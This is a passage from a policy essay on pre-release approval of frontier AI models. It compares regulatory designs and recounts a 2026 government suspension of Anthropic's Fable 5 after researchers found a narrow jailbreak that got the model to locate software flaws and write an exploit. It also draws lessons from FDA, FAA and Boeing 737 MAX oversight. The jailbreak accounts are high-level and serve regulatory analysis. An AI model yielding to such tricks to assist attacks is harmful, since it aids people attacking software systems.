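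A panel that Newsom appointed has recommended something similar for California, with a faster emergency power. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state would set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed verification organisations would run the tests and give the state their unredacted findings. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that officials might assign auditors to companies. A METR employee had told state senators that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories would keep working with them.

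The state could also order a company to shut down a model immediately if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which draws on a report by the Anadolu Agency, the order would stay in force while a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask the court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger, and lift the order once the danger had passed.

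California could therefore act first and argue in court afterwards. The court option in Anthropic's plan would usually require the court argument first, except for temporary measures against imminent danger. But the example might not qualify as an emergency in California either. Four successful attempts by paid testers show a weakness that a terrorist could use, and a judge might ask for evidence that somebody was about to use it. The panel's mandatory standards would matter more in such a case, but nobody has yet introduced the bill that would determine whether a model that failed them could still be sold. The panel's recommendations aren't binding, and legislators can't propose new bills until 7 December.

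### Approval before release

*Certified Safe* is the most detailed plan for requiring developers to wait for permission. It describes a Federal AI Administration, perhaps within the Department of Energy, that would follow a model through five phases, from the first ideas to its use by customers. A board would oversee each project and could stop it from moving to the next phase. Its members would be the agency's senior staff on the project, independent machine-learning experts and any consultants they ask for.

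To get permission for a training run, the developer has to predict how well the model will perform at several points during training, with a margin for error. If the prediction is too high, the developer commits itself to expensive, unnecessary precautions. If it is too low, the model will outperform it and the board may pause the training. For example, the board could stop the training a third of the way through if the model already matched the best existing ones.

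During training, the agency also writes the certification basis, a list of requirements that the model must meet. Under the proposal, these should be specific enough to test, as they are for aircraft, and complete enough that a model that meets them all is ready for release. The FAA added 32 special conditions to its standard rules for the Airbus A380, and a frontier model might need many more because hardly any standard rules exist for AI. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a "model deployment card", which sets out how the developer may deploy it and which safety measures must continue.

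Suppose the certification basis in the example required that skilled testers get useful biological help in fewer than 1 per cent of attempts. The evaluator recorded 4 successes in 50 attempts (8 per cent), and allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 2 and 19 per cent. The model therefore fails, and the developer can't release it on 1 March.

The developer's argument about libraries wouldn't help at this stage. It might have been a good argument for a looser requirement, but the developer should have made it during training. An advantage of writing the requirements early is that both sides argue about the standard before they know whom it favours. The developer could still fix the weakness and ask for another test. Testers would need about 300 independent attempts without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below 1 per cent. At the original pace of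 50 attempts in two weeks, this would take 12 weeks and move the release to late May. More testers could shorten the delay.

If the agency itself were late, the model would also have to wait. But if the list of requirements had mistakenly left out tests that spread a request over many questions, the model might have passed, and the developer would have had a strong claim to its deployment card.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who left Google in 2023, prefers the comparison with medicines. He told *The Guardian* that before releasing a model, companies should give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that it does more good than harm, according to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*. On the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions*, he said that a drug company has to do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince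 the FDA, and that this seemed "like the very least we should have for AI" (quoted in Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI*).

Hinton's proposal is more a principle than a design, and Financial Express points out that lawmakers and regulators would have to work out the exact rules. In the example, the developer would have the burden of proof, so an unresolved disagreement would keep the model off the market. But the authority would also have to weigh the model's benefits, which *Certified Safe* doesn't include in its test. The authority could approve a model with imperfect biological safeguards if it expected the model to speed up medical research enough, much as the FDA approves toxic cancer drugs. Good statistics might show that the model helps scientists, but they couldn't show how rarely it would help cause an epidemic, so the authority would be comparing a measured benefit with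 a guess about the risk.

Hinton supports his view with the history of thalidomide, a drug from the 1950s that caused severe birth defects. He accuses the technology companies of wanting to release their products and face lawsuits later. The drug's history in the United States also shows why deadlines matter. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, although the agency could extend the period. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the application incomplete, and each new submission restarted the 60-day period. She was still asking for evidence when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to the birth defects. The drug harmed thousands of children abroad, while *Certified Safe* cites 17 in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors.

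Under the 1938 law, a drug received permission automatically unless the FDA refused it in time. Congress ended automatic permission in 1962 and gave the FDA 180 days to review an application. OpenAI's rule for late evaluations would be weaker than the 1938 law, because that law let the FDA refuse a drug.

### While the two sides argue

| Design | Who tests the model? | Who decides on release? | What if the examiner is late? | Is the example model on sale on 1 March? |
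|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | A private verifier, if the developer hires one | The developer | Nothing changes | Yes |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISSI | The developer, which must publish the findings | The developer may release | Yes, with a public warning |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | The developer, if it has taken part | Unclear | Yes, if the tests are finished |
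| Anthropic's framework | The developer, with regular outside review | The developer; an agency or court can step in after a violation | The model stays available | Yes, unless the agency has already acted |
| EU AI Act | The developer and outside evaluators; the Commission can test too | The developer; the Commission can restrict or recall | The model stays available | Yes, at first |
| Recommendations for California | Licensed verifiers | Depends on the bill; the state can order an emergency shutdown | Depends on the bill | Unclear |
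| *Certified Safe* | The developer, under a plan agreed with the agency | The agency's board | The model stays unreleased | No |
| Hinton's proposal | The company supplies the evidence | An independent authority | Presumably the model stays unreleased | No |

*Certified Safe* argues that a regulator with the power to order recalls would in effect be an approval regulator, because it would control releases. This is partly true, since a developer that expected the Commission to withdraw its model would probably talk to officials before releasing it. But NHTSA can order car recalls, and carmakers still sell new models without asking its permission. The threat of a recall controls releases only if officials find problems quickly and companies believe they will act.

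The difference matters most when the facts are in dispute, as in the example. Suppose the developer and the authority argue for six months. If the developer turns out to be right, under *Certified Safe* it has lost six months of sales, and its customers have gone without a useful model that was safe enough. If the authority turns out to be right, attackers have had six months to find the trick the evaluator found, under a rule that lets the model stay on sale during the argument. The Commission or a California official could shorten that period by acting before a judge had ruled, as could the agency in Anthropic's plan if the danger was imminent.

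None of them could do much if the developer had published the weights on 1 March, because people would already have copies.

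## Pre-release review in the United States in 2026

Congress has enacted none of these designs, but federal officials forced one frontier model off the market in June 2026 and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public launch of another. No statute set how dangerous a model had to be before they could do this, so those few weeks are a useful example of review without a legal standard.

### The executive order of 2 June

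After Mythos Preview showed in April how well a model could hack, the White House began drafting an order on reviewing such models. President Trump planned to sign a broad version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he didn't like "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order he eventually signed gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in a draft.

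The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to produce a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmark was to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its early release to "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. Officials could therefore see a model well before the public does.

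The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so a model that was bad at hacking but could help someone make a virus would fall outside the order. The threshold determines only which models officials may examine. The order doesn't specify what a model must do to pass, or what should happen if officials dislike what they find.

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that because the designation is classified, the government can widen or narrow its review without public notice. The government could publish the threshold it applies and still keep the test itself secret. If the test were public, developers could train their models to do well on it and attackers could learn what the NSA looks for.

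The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This limit applies only to that section, so it doesn't guarantee that developers won't need permission. A later section preserves any authority that a department already has by law, and the Commerce Department used such an authority ten days after Trump signed the order.

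### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to selected organisations for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

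Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower trick that got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government heard about this, and officials telephoned Anthropic on Friday 12 June.

The two sides disagree about what happened on those calls. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source close to the company replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take the model down within 90 minutes, and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, which retells press reports, adds that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's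 findings and felt they had "proof". Amodei asked for more time and information, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department prohibiting any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, from accessing either model without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

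The central factual question is how much the trick unlocked. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic denied that the workaround exposed those abilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that several less capable models found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. If that is right, the suspension took away something attackers could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement described the trick only as asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, without mentioning the exploit.

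During the suspension Anthropic trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported trick more than 99 per cent of the time and sends the request to an older model. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often than before. Tom's Hardware noted that the model can still find the flaws, because the classifier only screens requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

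On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, after deciding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, according to Tech Policy Press. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. He wrote that his team had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. Trump's order, however, had disclaimed any system of permits. In his letter to the company, Lutnick said that officials had evaluated the "diversion risks", according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Another developer could not learn from these phrases what it has to show.

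Anthropic says government testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old ones were that strong, it is unclear why the model had to be taken down. CAISI may have measured something different from what worried the NSA, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

The episode also shows that any review before release can miss problems. Government testers had examined Fable 5, but Amazon found a new trick within three days of the launch. Another 30 days might have helped, but the government would still need some power to act on what people discover after release.

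### Whether the Commerce Department had the power

The Commerce Department used export-control law, which normally keeps weapons and sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known American use of export-control powers in this way.

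Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis "novel and uncertain". Commerce cited a rule on military-intelligence uses by people from listed countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied it to all foreigners, including those from allied countries, and didn't specify the military use. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

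The harder question is whether using a chatbot is an export. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country only if it involves a "release" of the technology. A Fable 5 user gets answers to questions but never sees the weights or the code. In 2016 the export bureau said that potential access to a technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works.

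The government's best answer is distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay disputes this argument because the same rules exclude compiled software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have little left to decide.

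Even if the order was lawful, it didn't fit the danger. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak while some of the company's own engineers could not. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a crate with a serial number.

Few people seem to have checked the decision before it took effect. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place or was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Tech Jacks Solutions' *Congress Demands Legal Justification for Fable 5 Export Controls in Bipartisan Letter* reported that members of both parties had already written to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the decision's legal and technical basis.

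### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Tech Portal's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout delayed amid US national security review* (2026) reported that the request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices, and that about 20 business customers might get the model first. McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reported that Sam Altman told his staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

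Altman said publicly that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider availability within weeks and said it shouldn't become permanent, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*.

Nobody ordered OpenAI to agree to all this. But the government had shut down a competitor's best model two weeks earlier, and OpenAI couldn't know what would happen if it refused. The framework meant to govern such requests didn't exist yet.

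Altman complained about who chose the customers, and a rule could have dealt with that. The government could publish the security conditions an early customer must meet, and the developer could then sell to anyone who met them.

### An unpublished framework and a one-page accord

The administration finished the framework roughly on schedule. A White House official confirmed this on 3 August and said that industry partners would discuss it at the White House the next day, but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The companies at the meeting presumably learned how the review works, but because the administration hadn't made the text public, their customers, smaller competitors and independent researchers could not.

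An even lighter step followed on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the companies agree in the one-page accord to adopt controls on their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, use an independent outside auditor, and have the board oversee the process. Trump called this "self-policing" and "morally binding", but no court can enforce a moral obligation, and the companies arrange these checks themselves.

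Crowell & Moring thought the White House had apparently reversed direction since June. Its tone did change, but the accord removed none of the government's powers. Commerce could presumably send another letter like June's to a company that had kept every promise in the accord.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report, or until about 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Its charter covers standards for advanced models and the harm that too much regulation could do, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The known decisions from its first meeting, in mid-October, were procedural. Members adopted the charter and asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, as RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence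 Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reported.

Clayton seems most interested in incidents. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, he said the group was considering a duty to report them, and mentioned that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He told developers that if their product hacks a website, "you are responsible". This approach would combine disclosure with some liability, but would leave open who may stop a release. Two House Democrats criticised the group, according to Hindustan Times. Lori Trahan objected that it had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Josh Gottheimer, whose November bill with Mike Lawler would make the NSA's review compulsory, questioned whether the group would produce concrete protections or just publicity.

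### Whether this is worse than open approval

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an "FDA for AI" but argues that what happened in June was worse, calling it "a licensing system in disguise". An agency like the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, give public reasons and allow appeals, and Congress limits what it can do. In June nobody knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough. Anthropic had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted, and the public learned about the jailbreak from the press.

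Most of this is fair, but Cato overstates its case when it concludes that companies that don't submit to the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. Anthropic let the government test Fable 5 before launch, so its treatment is poor evidence of what happens to companies that refuse. A developer might draw the more discouraging conclusion that cooperating doesn't protect it either.

The most serious suspicion is that politics influenced the government's decision to switch off Anthropic's best product. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had asked for formal limits on the military's use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. When talks failed, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a "supply chain risk". According to CBS News, the administration portrayed Anthropic as ideologically motivated.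 Anthropic sued, and a federal judge blocked the restrictions three months before the shutdown.

There is also evidence against favouritism. In the same month, two White House offices asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, to hold back its own model. Sacks wrote that the hope was for Anthropic to fix the problem and for Fable 5 to go "back into general release", according to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*. Fable 5 was back within three weeks. But Anthropic got an order rather than a request, perhaps because its model was already on sale, because officials thought it had been uncooperative, or because they disliked the company. Without a published standard, neither Anthropic nor the officials can show whether it was singled out.

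The administration had reasons for acting. The model was already in public use, officials believed they had proof that its safeguards had failed, and they reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse. Several people told Fox Business that the government had warned Anthropic this launch would be the first test case for Trump's order. But that warning is of limited use because the benchmark isn't due for another seven weeks.

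The administration could also quote Amodei, who two days before the suspension had called for a power to block models based on third-party assessment, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) reasonably observes that the government acted on one of his four risks, apparently prompted by a third party. But that third party, Amazon, wasn't an independent evaluator. It has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and builds competing models.

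Anthropic replied that the process was at fault. On the evening of the order, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Cato, one of the sharpest critics of approval, also wants Congress to write a statute, limited to significant risks and with checks on the regulators. Both blame the lack of rules, although Cato would presumably want far fewer than Anthropic.

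Clear rules would probably have helped with the dispute about the jailbreak. Anthropic has started to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. If the law had let the government suspend a model only when a jailbreak took attackers far beyond existing tools, the argument in June would have been about something testers could check, perhaps within days, by giving the same code to GPT-5.5 and comparing the results. An agency could set the threshold for suspension. The companies shouldn't, since they would all benefit from a lenient one.

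Anthropic also warned that if a single narrow jailbreak was enough for a recall, its competitors couldn't release anything either. It suspects that no developer can prevent every jailbreak today. The warning is right if the government used that standard for the recall, but nobody outside the government knows whether it did.

Written rules wouldn't remove the risk of political interference. Cato says the FDA itself can impose extra reviews on drugs for political reasons, and a statute would also have to let officials act quickly in an emergency, before the evidence is settled. But the statute could limit how long they act without explaining themselves. If the emergency order had lapsed after seven days without a public explanation, Commerce would have had to publish its evidence, with dangerous details removed, by 19 June or let Fable 5 return.

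## What approval costs and how it can fail

Written rules might have prevented some of the dispute between Anthropic and the government in June 2026, but even a fair and open authority keeps people waiting while it examines a product, and it sometimes approves one that kills people. Decades of regulating medicines and aircraft provide evidence on both problems and on how the public benefits from approval.

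### What the public gets

According to AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the FDA helped turn a trade in snake oil into a market whose medicines people travel to the United States to buy. The argument is that companies find out how a drug works when they have to do so before selling it, and that others then learn from the results.

In 1962, Congress began requiring proof that drugs worked. The FDA then had outside scientists review drugs already on the market. By 1984, it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051, nearly a third, ineffective, though all of them had passed the FDA's safety review.

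Compulsory trials still catch drugs that are ineffective or unsafe. In 2017 the FDA described 22 products that had looked promising in mid-sized trials and then disappointed in large ones. Fourteen didn't work, one was unsafe and seven were both. The agency picked these cases, so they don't show how often this happens, but without the large trials companies might have sold all 22.

Flying has also become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022, a period that includes both 737 MAX crashes. Better engines, pilot training and accident investigation contributed to this improvement along with certification.

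The main benefit of requiring approval for AI might be that somebody would have to produce the evidence. The AI Now Institute points out that the debate has concentrated on harm and neglected whether the products do what their makers claim. But the institute thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications better than general-purpose models, because nobody can list all the uses of such a model in advance. AI also has few equivalents of the doctors and insurers who can refuse a drug that the FDA approved too easily.

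### What waiting costs

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they were "proven safe," like drugs. The Out of Control newsletter article *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replied that the FDA kills people by keeping good drugs from them. People blame officials when a drug they approved does harm, but hardly ever for the patients in the "invisible graveyard" who died waiting for approval.

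The article's main example is beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease and reached Europe years before the United States. It says the delays caused thousands of deaths a year but cites no study. Critics often quote a figure of 10,000 lives a year, which goes back to the pharmacologist William Wardell and concerned practolol, a beta blocker sold in Britain. British doctors later found that practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. American patients went without a drug that probably saved lives, but they also avoided its side effects.

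More systematic studies also found large losses. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and that patients had lost more than they gained. But discovering drugs was becoming harder in other countries too. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had lighter rules, and found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the American decline would otherwise have matched Britain's, regulation roughly halved the productivity of American drug research.

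The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 provides a cleaner test because it sped up reviews without lowering the legal standard. Companies began paying fees, and the FDA hired more reviewers and promised to decide most applications by a deadline. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

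In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the effects of this law. They found that patients and companies gained $14 billion to $31 billion, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 life-years. They put the harm at no more than about 56,000 life-years, assuming that faster review caused every safety withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

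The life-years gained are money converted into health, not a count of patients, and the published figures imply a rate of $100,000 per life-year. The limit on harm also looks too low. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the painkiller Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, and noted that about 44 per cent of such cases were fatal. Even the lower figure implies nearly 39,000 deaths, and if each victim lost only two years of life, Vioxx alone would exceed the limit.

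Deadlines may also make reviews worse. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that after 1992, FDA drug approvals bunched up just before the deadline. For priority drugs, the approval rate was about eight times as high in the sixth month, when time ran out, as in the fourth. Among 337 drugs followed after approval, those approved in the two months before the deadline had 6.9 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal as other drugs, and 3.3 times the odds of a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

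The FDA had already disputed an earlier version of this finding. According to CTV News, the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among last-minute approvals, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later reported errors in the Harvard data. After correcting these and allowing for other explanations, they said the link was neither robust nor significant. Safety withdrawals are rare, so a handful of drugs can change the result.

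Faster review probably helped patients on balance, although by less than the life-year figures suggest. It is unclear whether the deadlines themselves did harm. The deadlines came with money to hire more reviewers, so the hiring is the safest part for AI regulators to copy.

How cautious a regulator should be also depends on what it is regulating. Drug trials conventionally allow a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would do the least harm, counting both bad approvals and missed cures. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no good treatment, they got 23.9 to 27.8 per cent, which made the conventional threshold much too strict. For prostate cancer they got 1.2 to 1.5 per cent, which made it somewhat too lax.

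### Reviews and the pace of AI

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model changed about every seven weeks between February 2024 and June 2026. At that rate, the leading model would change about five times during an eight-month review, the FDA's target for a priority drug. It would usually change at least once even in the 60 days that the Gottheimer–Lawler bill allows.

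If every developer has to wait 60 days for approval, every model arrives 60 days late, but models still come out about seven weeks apart. The delay would grow only if models arrived faster than the authority could review them. With a new application every three weeks and 60-day reviews, the authority would need enough staff to run about three reviews at once.

Developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years, which critics also compare with the 10 to 15 months a model stays useful, but most of those years go to laboratory work and trials, not the FDA's review. A trial of a heart drug, for example, has to wait to see whether patients have heart attacks. Testers can run a model thousands of times in a day, though some tests, such as watching it in limited use, will always take weeks.

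Even a two-month wait forces doctors, programmers and scientists to use an older model. People who defend computer networks have to use it too, unless they get early access. If the wait costs the public $5 billion, it is worthwhile only if the review lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by more than half a percentage point. Nobody can measure that reduction for a frontier model. It is close to zero for a model with no dangerous abilities, so delaying such a model would not be worthwhile.

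The "invisible graveyard" argument may even work the other way for AI, and an AI authority could easily become too quick to approve. People harmed by delay can organise, as more than 1,000 AIDS patients and activists did when they protested outside the FDA in 1988. Frontier developers are among the richest companies in the world, and millions of customers would notice a late release. The people who would be harmed by a bad release don't know in advance who they are.

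### When the examiner works for the company

The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX are the best-known failure of strict approval. The FAA relied heavily on its delegates inside Boeing and didn't properly understand what it was approving.

Boeing was competing with a more efficient Airbus and wanted airlines to treat the MAX as just another 737. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to play down MCAS, the new software that pushed the aircraft's nose down automatically. In 2013 Boeing staff worried that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification work and training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. One of the employees acting for the FAA agreed, according to a report that the Democratic majority of the House transportation committee published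 in September 2020.

Boeing then made MCAS stronger. The original design could move the stabiliser on the aircraft's tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, and the final one by 2.5 degrees, including at low speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training said they didn't. By the time the FAA approved the aircraft, the agency had handed much of the work on MCAS to Boeing's own unit. That unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had just over 40. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had felt undue pressure.

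The first crash of a 737 MAX was in October 2018. That December, FAA staff estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life if nobody fixed the software, called MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second one crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

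Investigators disagreed about how far delegation was to blame. An international panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. But a committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was effective, and that certifying the MAX as a completely new aircraft wouldn't have made it safer. Both could be right, because FAA engineers who didn't know that MCAS had changed might have missed the danger even if they had done all the work themselves.

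Private AI evaluators aren't employees of the developer, which is an improvement on Boeing's arrangement, but they may still lack information they need. A developer could give its model new tools after the evaluator had finished, much as Boeing strengthened MCAS, and the evaluator's report would still look reassuring. An AI law should require developers to report such changes to both the evaluator and the authority. The authority also needs enough experts of its own to repeat part of the evaluation. Congress took similar steps for aircraft in December 2020, when it required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS and gave the FAA the power to approve each person who acts on its behalf.

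An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays also has a reason to please it. Unusually good evidence of this comes from Gujarat in India, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 that the auditors recorded only 7 per cent of plants as breaking the limit for airborne particles, when the true share was 59 per cent.

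The researchers then ran an experiment with 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants cut their pollution. Repeat checks might achieve less in AI, because a judgement about catastrophic risk is harder to check than a chimney reading, but random assignment and central payment would be easy to copy.

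### Capture

A government examiner can also come to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this usually happens, and that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out.

The AI Now Institute sees a risk of regulatory capture in the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. The fees fund enough reviewers, but the agency has to account for its budget to the companies whose drugs it reviews. The prospect of industry jobs can also lead to capture. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad found in 2016 that 15 of 26 cancer-drug reviewers who had left the FDA later worked or consulted for the drug industry. This doesn't prove that any of them had been lenient, because a reviewer can also impress a future employer by being good at finding problems.

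The danger is probably greater for AI, since there are only about five frontier developers and they employ most of the experts. A reviewer who offended two of them would have few places left to work. A levy that Congress set and spent would at least keep developers from controlling the authority's budget. Better pay and a waiting period before reviewers could join a developer would also help, though the waiting period would make recruitment harder.

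Regulatory capture can happen under lighter rules too. A company can influence an auditor under a disclosure law, or persuade an agency not to use its power to block a release. But influence over an approval decision is especially valuable to a company, and approval also lets it tell customers that the government has checked its product.

### Who can afford to wait

The examination itself would cost a frontier developer very little. At the rate of Apollo's work for OpenAI, examining a developer for four risks would take about eight person-years. If each person-year cost $500,000, the total would be $4 million, far less than training a frontier model costs.

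Waiting for approval costs a new company more than an established one. A start-up that spends $50 million a month and has no other product would spend $100 million during a 60-day review before it earned anything. An established developer would wait just as long but could keep selling its previous model.

Ariel Dora Stern found in 2017 that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk medical device waited about 7 months, or 34 per cent, longer than the companies that followed it. Small firms were less likely to go first. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay, but approvals became faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines for a type of device. So part of the delay came from companies not knowing what the FDA required, and an AI authority could reduce similar delays by publishing its requirements.

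Small companies do survive in medicine. The FDA waives its application fee of several million dollars for a small business's first drug. Many small firms invent drugs, then sell them to a large company or partner with one before the most expensive trials. Patients still get the drugs, but this makes large companies larger. AI start-ups might do the same, which would add to concerns about a few companies controlling the technology.

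Most current proposals exempt small firms by setting a minimum for revenue, spending or training compute. This largely answers the complaint that approval would overwhelm university laboratories and ordinary start-ups. It does less for companies just big enough to challenge the leaders, which matter most to competition. Such a company would have to meet all the requirements at once, while its rivals would already know how to deal with the authority. The government could pay for a new entrant's first examination and move it to the front of the queue.

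Size exemptions are also safe only if small companies don't have dangerous models. That is mostly true while training is so expensive, but an exemption based on revenue would cover a company that had few customers but had raised enough from investors to train a dangerous model.

### Models that never apply

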